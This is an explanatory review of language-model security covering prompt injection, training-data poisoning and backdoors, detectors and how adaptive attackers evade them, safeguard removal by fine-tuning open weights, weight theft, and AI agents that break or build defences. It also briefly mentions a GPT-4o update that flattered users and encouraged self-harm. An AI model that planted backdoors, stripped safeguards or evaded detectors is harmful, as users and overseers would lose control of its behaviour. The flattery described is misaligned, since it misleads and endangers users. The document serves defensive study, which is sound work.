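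The searches found attempts but did not measure how many agents obeyed. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which suggests that people were sharing tools. By August, Underhill (2026) was reporting in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing such tools.

Researchers still break into finished products. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Claude for Chrome (Anthropic's browser agent) and an agent's memory.

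### Do developers expect to solve it?

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Anthropic was similarly cautious about a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker, which PYMNTS describes as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem. Both companies have since published much lower rates, but neither result guarantees that an agent is safe.

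David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. He advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop it, and says a language model may be unsuitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

For everything else he recommends a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its permissions should drop to that person's. An assistant could then summarise a stranger's email, but while doing so it couldn't search the user's files or send mail in the user's name, because the stranger can't do those things.

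## Can poisoned training data and planted backdoors be detected?

An attacker can plant text in a model's training data. The aim is often to create a backdoor, a behavior that stays hidden until a trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in the input. Ordinary tests miss backdoors because they almost never include the trigger.

Researchers can now find some backdoors, mostly simple ones in fairly small models. But cryptographers have shown that a dishonest developer can build certain models with backdoors that no efficient test will find.

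### Ways into the training data

Developers take much of their training text from the public web, so anyone who can publish there has some chance of reaching it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments posted under web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for language and quality. The overall chance for a random page is therefore

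$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At that rate, getting 250 documents into the data would take about 190,000 attempts. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real sites and tested the filters of only one open dataset, so a company's own filters may do better or worse. Online advertisements did not work as a route because the crawler saves a page before they load.

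Some public image collections list web addresses instead of storing the pictures. Someone who buys an expired address can change what later users download from it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of one such collection, LAION-400M, at about $60.

Attackers can also poison the later stages of training, when the model learns from example answers and people's ratings. Contractors often supply this data, and some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports that a few harmless-looking examples, in which the model answers only "Sure", can be enough to make it give harmful answers after fine-tuning.

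### 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made of ordinary text, a trigger and random tokens. These documents planted a harmless behaviour in which the model wrote gibberish after the trigger.

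The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference to the attack's success.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

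The pretraining result shows that 250 documents can make a model output gibberish, but not that they could teach it to do something useful to a criminal, such as writing insecure code, or that a backdoor would survive later safety training. More training on clean text weakened a similar backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Gibberish is also easier to remove from training data than false claims. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it, and Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims.

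Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the study, argues that the attacker's main problem is getting any text into the dataset, rather than the number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could simply make that page longer.

### A harmful backdoor that survives later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both missing pieces in a follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The poisoned documents looked like technical notes and stated as fact that a certain situation called for a certain command, which would download and run a script controlled by the attacker.

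They tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that the attacker has to plant in something the agent reads. The other was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which might appear on a target's computers without the attacker putting it there.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare characters | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

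These figures are the percentage of test prompts for which the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries, so the success rate per try could be much lower, perhaps 8% where the table gives 92.7%. Without a trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of tries, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tasks.

The attack used far more poisoned documents than the gibberish attack did. The team calculates that 2,500 documents make up 0.0005% of the data, so 0.1% is about 500,000. With 2,500 documents and the rare characters, the largest agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. With 20 times as many documents, it did so on 0.8%, which suggests that both figures are mostly noise from single training runs. The backdoor survived, but nobody has shown that a few hundred documents can plant a reliable, harmful backdoor during pretraining.

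It's also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. They clearly were in experiments by Hu and colleagues, but Graf and colleagues found the reverse when they taught models to prefer one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. Before instruction training, the poison shifted the preferences of both their smallest model (65 million parameters) and their largest (1.3 billion) by about 19 percentage points. Afterwards, 7.4 points of the shift remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. The two studies' results may differ because clean training includes many ordinary questions but nothing that contradicts a rule about a rare trigger.

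### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Someone who trains the model has more options than someone who plants web pages. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm for a loan-approval program. The firm could keep a secret key and use it to change any application very slightly so that the program approves it. They prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the firm can hide such a backdoor in two ways.

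One method can hide a backdoor in any model from testers who can only send queries. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a component that treats part of each input as a signature on the rest and overrides the model's output if the signature is valid. To find even one input that triggers the backdoor, a tester would have to forge a signature. Someone who can read the weights might notice the added component, because the construction does not hide it.

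The other way works even against testers who can see the weights and the training data. The main version applies to a network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right)$$

An honest firm draws *g*<sub>i</sub> and *b*<sub>i</sub> at random, leaves them fixed and trains only the weights *w*<sub>i</sub>. A dishonest firm picks each *g*<sub>i</sub> so that its product with a secret vector is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding the secret vector to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and flips the answer. Distinguishing these values from random ones is as hard as solving certain lattice problems, on which cryptographers base encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

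This proof doesn't cover models trained in the usual way, which have many layers and adjust all of them. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to deep networks, but the first layer must still be random and frozen. It also describes a 2024 construction for language models that is far too inefficient to use and requires even the honest models to contain deliberately scrambled programs. Two other 2026 papers, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, deal with pre-trained image classifiers. The theory is getting closer to real systems, but it hasn't reached ordinary language models in a practical form.

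Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison data doesn't get this protection. If labelled examples can teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. The argument is limited because a defender who doesn't yet know about the backdoor has no such examples.

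### What detectors have found

Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, relies on models memorising some of their training data. It samples text from a model without a prompt and searches that text for the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence).

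The scanner is suited to triggers that are fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's sampling step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, and only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. Other triggers are even less like a phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) deals with backdoors that respond to who is speaking, and cites others that respond to fragments scattered through a conversation or to fine-tuning itself.

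Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers without running the model. A calculation on the weights identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 backdoors in two small language models. When an attacker who knew the method altered different layers, it succeeded on 0 of 16 backdoors, and the attack worked as well as before in the eight models where this was measured. As with jailbreak defences, we can conclude little from a detection rate unless the method has also been tested against attackers who know it.

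For image generators, *TokenScanner* (2026) checks small add-on files that users download to change a model's style or subject. It caught 96.55% of backdoored files and wrongly flagged 10.95% of clean ones. If one file in 100 had a backdoor, more than nine in ten alarms would be false. The scanner also ranks possible triggers and put the true one first 89.4% of the time, so users could check many of these alarms by trying the top-ranked trigger.

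Screening prompts for triggers works less well. In *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), a gibberish detector flagged 70% of prompts in which look-alike characters replaced ordinary letters, but every scanner tested missed nearly all triggers made of normal words.

### Why finding a backdoor doesn't remove it

A detector may show that something is wrong with a model without showing what to change. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched language after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing the switch required turning off other features.

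Knowing one trigger may not be enough to stop an attacker. Kaneko points out that a backdoor can respond to a class of inputs, such as a style of writing, so the attacker can produce a new trigger for each one the developer blocks.

Developers can also weaken a backdoor they haven't found. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning on clean data cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 8% in a 3-billion-parameter model, to 20% in a 7-billion one and to 7% in a 30-billion one. Reinforcement learning afterwards did not reliably remove what remained of the backdoor. When the attacker had designed the backdoor to last, its success rate after fine-tuning was still 21% to 74%. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure these rates, so can't tell whether the backdoor has been weakened.

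Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that randomised smoothing, which runs the model on noisy copies of the input, can neutralise a backdoor without detecting it, but only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input. An attacker who knows the noise level can plan a larger change.

### Backdoors in the architecture or the compiler

Retraining does not remove a backdoor built into a network's architecture. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys attacks that add a hidden branch to a network's design. The branch stays inactive until it detects a trigger, then overrides the normal answer. In one experiment the survey describes, Langford and colleagues erased all the weights of an image classifier and retrained it on clean pictures. The architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while an ordinary one worked less than 2%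 of the time. Only 37% of the professional reviewers in the same team's study noticed the added branch.

A compiler can also add such a branch when it translates a network for a particular chip. ImpNet, a demonstration of this attack, leaves the original design and weights clean, so inspecting them does not reveal the backdoor.

Over six months, the security company Protect AI scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face, a site where many people share and download models. It flagged 352,000 problems in 51,700 models, and some of the flags were for suspicious branches. Childress and colleagues caution that nobody has publicly shown that those branches can be triggered, so the total is not a count of attacks.

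### What records could prove

A digital signature on a downloaded model shows that it is the file the developer published, but not that the developer was honest or that the training data was clean.

In principle, a firm could go further and prove that it ran an agreed training program on agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because their second kind of backdoor changes only those numbers. The customer could supply them, or several independent servers could generate them together. The proof takes much more work to produce than the training itself, and it doesn't help a customer who relies on the firm to choose the training method.

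Even a perfect proof of training would still pass if the agreed dataset contained a poisoned page. Records of where each document came from could at least help a developer trace a backdoor to its source after someone finds it. Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of a page saved at different times and treating newly added comments with more suspicion.

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions. Whatever the trigger, their backdoor works only if the agent runs the attacker's command, and ordinary software can block an unfamiliar download until a person approves it.

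## What protects a model once an attacker has its weights?

Software that blocks an agent's suspicious commands works only on a computer the defender controls. An attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model or stolen a closed one can run it on their own computer, with no filter and no account for a company to ban. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights, which the attacker can also change.

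The best protection so far is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. If a developer instead trains a finished model to refuse or forget, an attacker can usually undo that with a little more training.

### Hidden or removed

The most common way to tamper with a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on chosen examples. An attacker can also prune the model (delete some of its weights) or alter its activations as it runs.

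A developer can't recall a model's weights after releasing them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it is an open-weight model, downloaded more than three million times a month.

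Most safety training hides a capability without removing it. A model trained to refuse questions about viruses still contains the information needed to answer them, so an attacker only has to remove the refusal. If the information is missing, the attacker has to train the model on it, which should take far more examples. How quickly fine-tuning restores a capability is therefore a good test of whether it was hidden or removed.

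### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight of them to Llama 3 8B. They measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Guessing gives a score of 25%. These are the results for four of the methods.

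| Method | Score after unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Circuit Breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Fine-tuning a model protected by Circuit Breakers brought back most of the biology knowledge that seemed to be gone when the model was tested only with prompts, using at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. The knowledge must still have been in the models, because so few examples could hardly teach them that much biology. TAR resisted fine-tuning best, but its model could barely hold a conversation.

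O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found even clearer evidence in *Deep Ignorance* that unlearning hides knowledge. They took a model protected by Circuit Breakers and fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text unrelated to the forbidden biology, and the protection quickly failed. A company that adapted such a model for ordinary office work could accidentally remove the safeguard.

### Training a model to resist tampering

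TAR was an attempt to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, extended adversarial training from altered inputs to altered weights. At each step, the developer simulates several fine-tuning attacks on the current weights θ and then adjusts θ so that those attacks would achieve less:

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{resist}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{2}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

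The first term is low when the attacked model remains unsure of its answers on the forbidden subject. The second is low when the model keeps its other abilities, and the two λs set how much each term counts. Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker with limited computation, such as enough for 500 fine-tuning steps. They tested the method against up to 26 attacks and reported that it resisted hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

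Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) then repeated three of the original attacks on the published TAR model in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, running each five times and changing only the random seed. The best run of each attack scored above 60% on WMDP-Bio, close to the original model's score. The first evaluation's results fell within the range of the new ones, so they were not wrong, but the evaluation had included too few attempts.

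Qi and colleagues also found out why some attacks had failed. TAR made the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, which damaged the model before it could relearn anything. Common training settings that start with smaller updates avoided the problem. TAR also made the model much worse at ordinary tasks. Its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense.

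Newer defences have done little better. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, with 40 trials of different settings for each combination of attack and model. They scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1 and counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general-knowledge test. Without that limit, some attacks would have looked more effective than they were. One made Qwen3-8B comply with harmful requests but cut its general-knowledge score from 59% to 18%, so its help might have been worthless.

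Even with the limit, the worst attack on each model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. Seven defences that the team applied themselves also failed against the full set of attacks. A larger model did no better in a preliminary test, where fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought Llama 3 70B to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

The defences were more useful against a weak attack limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful examples. After tuning, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. That could help a company whose fine-tuning data contains a few harmful examples, but a deliberate attacker has no reason to stay within these limits. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) also reports that models hardened against fine-tuning were still vulnerable to simpler methods that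 involve no training.

### Leaving dangerous material out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent the model from learning the material in the first place. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list compiled from biology papers, or 8 to 9% of the documents. A less strict version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which could restore harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation, and the team saw no loss of ability in other subjects.

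Because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a second test in which the model never saw the choices side by side.

The filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 305 million tokens of the missing biology, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text restored none of the knowledge, as expected if the models had never learned it.

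But the attacker can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but not when the attacker also fine-tuned the model. No combination of defences withstood both attacks together.

It is unclear how much this weakness matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper may not need the model. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that finding the paper takes knowledge too. They note that human experts search better than novices, so a model that knows no virology may also be bad at looking things up, but they know of no tests of this on large models.

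According to Casper and colleagues, filtering works best for whole fields of technical knowledge and poorly for general tendencies such as toxic language. It is also unclear how to filter out skills for attacking computer systems without losing those for defending them. One attempt at filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective. The results from *Deep Ignorance* are encouraging, but they come from small models and one subject. Larger models might need stricter filters because they learn more from each document.

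### Tampering as a way to measure capability

Tampering is useful to testers as well as attackers. Prompt attacks can miss some of a model's capabilities, and fine-tuning is a more direct way to find them.

Che and colleagues compared tampering attacks, such as fine-tuning, with prompt attacks on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had undergone unlearning. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of them. It also matched or beat private attacks from the UK's AI Security Institute, which most of the team had not seen, on 60 of the 65. Tampering also took less computation than the leading prompt attacks. A company that keeps its weights secret could therefore fine-tune its own model to estimate what a future jailbreak might extract.

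The exceptions show that the estimate is not a guaranteed upper limit. All 65 versions also came from the same model, and most were snapshots from the same few training runs, so they amount to far fewer than 65 separate tests.

An attacker is most likely to tamper with an open-weight model, so a test should include tampering to cover that attack. Yet Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by deliberately fine-tuning it to be harmful. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) likewise found no sign in developers' public documents that they tested their models thoroughly with the safeguards removed.

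### Copying a model without breaking in

An attacker can learn something about a closed model's weights just by using it. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. A language model's last layer multiplies a list *h* of *d* numbers by a matrix *W* to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary:

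$$z = W h$$

The list *z* may hold 100,000 scores, but only *d* numbers, perhaps 2,000, determine them. Anyone who collects more than *d* lists of scores can work out *d*, and then *W* up to a change of coordinates. OpenAI and Google restricted their interfaces in response to this attack. It cannot copy a whole model, because the same algebra doesn't work on the earlier layers.

A developer could also publish most of a model and keep a few layers on its own servers. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. Nobody knows how quickly reconstruction gets harder as the model or the hidden part gets larger.

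Distillation copies a model's behaviour instead of its weights. A rival sends the model many requests and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each accused Chinese developers of doing this. Anthropic alleged that three companies had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect millions of answers from Claude. Outsiders can't easily check such claims because the account records are private, and the number of answers doesn't show how much the rival models improved. Distillation is hard to block because each request may look like normal use. A model trained this way may not refuse the requests that the original refuses.

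### Guarding stored weights

An attacker who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND Corporation report by Nevo and colleagues, describes 38 ways to attack a company's weights and five levels of security, ranging from one meant to stop amateurs to one meant to stop the most capable governments. Nevo and colleagues thought the highest level was not yet achievable and that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

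A large model's size helps defenders because its weights take longer to copy. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up a terabyte. If a company limited the data leaving the servers that hold them to one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy them all, which gives the company time to notice. This limit doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

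After a theft, the company has no more control over the model than the publisher of an open-weight model has. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that can show whether two models were trained independently. These tests might help prove that a product contains stolen weights, but they can't stop anyone from using a private copy. Filtering the training data would still help after a theft, so it is worth considering for closed models too.

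### How to state durability

Developers of tamper-resistant models often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps or examples. Casper and colleagues found that the best of these defences withstand only several hundred steps when other researchers test them. Part of the problem is that the amount of text per step varies. *Deep Ignorance* used 10,000 steps of 16 pieces of text each, while some of the attacks on TAR used 1,000 steps of 64, so *Deep Ignorance* used ten times as many steps but only 2.5 times as much text.

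Qi and colleagues suggest learning from the ratings given to safes. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. The rating names the attacker, the tools and the limit. For a model, money is a better limit than time, because nobody will interrupt someone working on their own copy. A comparable measure would be the most dangerous capability that any attack *a* can recover within a budget *B*:

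$$R(B) = \max_{\substack{\text{cost}(a)\,\le\, B\\ \text{loss of general ability}\,\le\, 10\%}} \text{capability}\big(a(\theta)\big)$$

The cost should include failed runs, training data and expert labour as well as computation. Testers can only find a lower bound on *R*, so they should search over many settings, as Hossain and colleagues did, and publish the whole curve. They should also plot the same curve for an unprotected model and for one that never learned the subject. If a defence removes the knowledge, its curve should be close to that of the model that never learned the subject.

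Even the best result is modest by this measure. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* took 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about $100 at $3 per processor-hour. The filtered models were still resisting when the attack ended, but a serious attacker could spend far more. The expense also has to deter the best-funded attacker, because one person can retrain a model and upload it for everyone else. Thousands of open-weight language models with their safeguards removed are already online.

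## Which problems should researchers work on next?

The 8/255 limit gives image researchers a problem with exact rules. Language models raise much vaguer problems. Some researchers think the field should define small, exact problems for language models too. Others think the field has spent long enough on artificial problems and should work on the systems people use.

### Exact problems and real systems

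Rando and colleagues argue that language models have made security harder to define, solve and evaluate. They accept work aimed at either real-world security or scientific understanding, but want each paper to state which it is pursuing. For real-world security, they think it is enough to demonstrate an attack whose potential harm is clear and immediate, even if nobody can measure that harm precisely. For scientific understanding, they recommend formal sub-problems with rules as exact as the 8/255 limit for photographs, because they believe that researchers who can't make progress on exact problems have little hope of solving vaguer ones.

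*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) suggests testing for one easily recognised behaviour at a time, such as using slurs when told to, because a program can detect a slur more reliably than a judge can detect harm. It also suggests grading attack methods on goals a computer can check, such as extracting a key from a model trained to hide it. It recommends that academics work mainly on open-weight models and shared leaderboards, and that companies keep fixed versions of their closed models available for research.

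| Research agenda | Supporters | What would count as progress |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sub-problems | Schwinn and colleagues; Rando and colleagues, for scientific work | Better results under fixed rules, which other teams can reproduce |
| Demonstrations on real systems | Rando and colleagues, for security work | An attack with clear and immediate potential harm |
| Layers of protection | Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI | Attacks that take longer to find, with few harmless requests blocked |
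| Guaranteed safe AI | Dalrymple and colleagues | A proof that a system meets a specification, given a model of the world |

### Objections to exact problems

One objection is that the real security problems are the messy ones. The 8/255 limit was always a stand-in for real attacks, and a network that resists every attack within it may still be insecure. Rando and colleagues note that researchers could have set similar limits for language models, such as a fixed-length prefix, but mostly chose to study unconstrained attackers.

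Schwinn and colleagues themselves give good evidence for this objection. Image classifiers that resisted small pixel changes could still fail when the colours were changed or a printed patch was added. Putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get past most of the leading language models of 2024. Automated attacks had missed this, and a test that let the attacker change only a few words might have missed it too.

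Another objection is that a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, which should be easier than classifying every picture correctly. Some researchers therefore look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that signals a forbidden answer, however the model words it. Rando and colleagues reply that researchers once detected altered images in a similar way, until new attacks got past the detectors. Circuit Breakers, a defence based on this idea, later failed against every adaptive attack that Nasr and colleagues tested.

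Layers of protection might also be enough. Unlike a small change to a photograph, text has a meaning that a filter can examine, and Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that filters have done well in practice. This seems the strongest objection, since filters have made some attacks far more difficult. Designs that limit what a fooled agent can do have also improved security without solving any exact problem, so the claim that exact problems must come first is too strong. But companies judge their filters by searching for attacks, and researchers could use an exact problem to test how good that search is.

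### A test with a hidden key

The hidden key can be turned into a problem as exact as the one for photographs. Suppose a small open-weight model has a random 12-digit key in its instructions and must reveal it only to users who give a ten-token password. The test consists of 100 requests for the key, each 50 tokens long and without the password. The attacker can see the weights and replace up to *k* tokens of a request *x*, so the permitted requests are

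$$C_k(x) = \{x' : x' \text{ has 50 tokens and differs from } x \text{ in at most } k \text{ places}\}$$

The attack succeeds if the 12-digit key appears in the answer, so no judge is needed. A random guess would be right only once in a trillion tries. The model always chooses its most likely next token, so the same request always gets the same answer. A model that never revealed the key would fail the usefulness test, because it must still answer users who give the password.

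With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of permitted versions of each request grows quickly.

| Tokens the attacker may change | Permitted requests |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 million |
| 2 | 12 trillion |
| 5 | 2 × 10³¹ |

When only one token may change, researchers can try every version of each request and find the exact share of requests that a one-token change can break. If a 1-billion-parameter model processes about 70 tokens per try, the 5 million tries for each request take about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, or roughly an hour on one graphics processor. Testing 100 requests would cost about $300 at $3 per processor-hour.

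Researchers could then measure how much an attack method misses. If the full search broke 30 requests and a gradient search broke only 12 of them, the gradient search would have missed 60% of the weaknesses. It would probably miss more with five changed tokens, where nobody can check every version, but researchers would have a measured starting point. Image researchers had an easier check, because an attack that failed on an undefended classifier was almost certainly faulty, but Schwinn and colleagues point out that automatic attacks on language models often fail even when there is no defence.

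Another suggestion for making sure that a successful attack exists is to train the model to give up the key in response to a short hidden trigger. But if the model responds only to the exact trigger, the attacker gets no hint of being close and has to guess it like a password. If the attacker failed, researchers would learn little about how well it finds ordinary weaknesses.

The test would also miss attacks that rewrite the whole request or take place over a long conversation. If the model leaked the key backwards or spelled out in words, the program would count the answer as safe. Most importantly, a perfect score would not show that a model can recognise a dangerous request, because harm is harder to define than a secret number.

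### AI agents that break defences

AI agents might do much of this research. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break published defences for image classifiers. Each agent received a description of a defence and its code, and had to write a program that altered images to fool the defended classifier. Success is easy to check by running the classifier on those images.

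A March 2025 study tested AI agents on breaking 51 implementations of defences taken from researchers' own code and 24 that teachers had rewritten as exercises. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The agent that did best on the real defences broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. Giving an agent the published paper that showed how to break a defence did not help significantly. These results are weak evidence about current models, but they are a reason not to judge agents by tidy exercises.

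The team's difficulty in building the test also supports the call for reproducible work. They found 211 suitably varied defences with public code, but after a few hours' work on each, they could run only those from 46 papers.

By March 2026, AI agents were improving attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), agents started from a library of existing attacks on language models and developed new ones without human help. A program scored each new method under a fixed computing budget. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model for screening text, the agents' methods succeeded on up to 80% of test requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while no existing method exceeded 50%.

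The 21% and 80% figures don't measure a year's progress in agents, because the agents in *Claudini* started with working attacks and a scoring program, while those in *AutoAdvExBench* had to understand untidy code written by other people. The new attacks were also white-box, so an attacker without the weights might do worse. Still, *Claudini* argues that every new defence should be tested against at least this kind of automated search.

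AI agents could make it routine for outsiders to retest language-model defences. Schwinn and colleagues worried in 2025 that few would do so because the work was so expensive. Nasr and colleagues broke a dozen defences later that year, but they used large computing budgets and hundreds of human contestants.

### AI agents that build defences

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which Anthropic researchers and colleagues published in August, provides the best evidence for automated defence research. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models. Two of the ten, complying with jailbreaks and obeying prompt injections, are robustness problems. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on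 one GPU, and built on those that worked.

The agents' score on each test *b* was the share of the possible improvement they achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

Raising a model's score from 40% to 70%, for example, closes half the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five tests, so it was zero if any test showed no improvement. The team rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

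The leading method for each of the ten behaviours also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Training against only one test did not produce improvements that carried over, which suggests that researchers should use several different exact problems together.

The methods may have produced robust models, but these results can't show it. The jailbreak tests used three types of attack, chosen in advance: an added string, a role-play and a reworded request. The team also ran open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, but did not test the finished model against an attacker trained to break it. Such an attacker defeated Meta-SecAlign's training after a simpler adaptive attack had mostly failed.

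The comparison with people is also uneven. The agents beat 28 experienced researchers on all seven behaviours for which the researchers had submitted ideas. But each person had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing the results, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not direct. The scoring rule may have hurt the researchers too, since an idea that helped on four tests but not the fifth would score zero.

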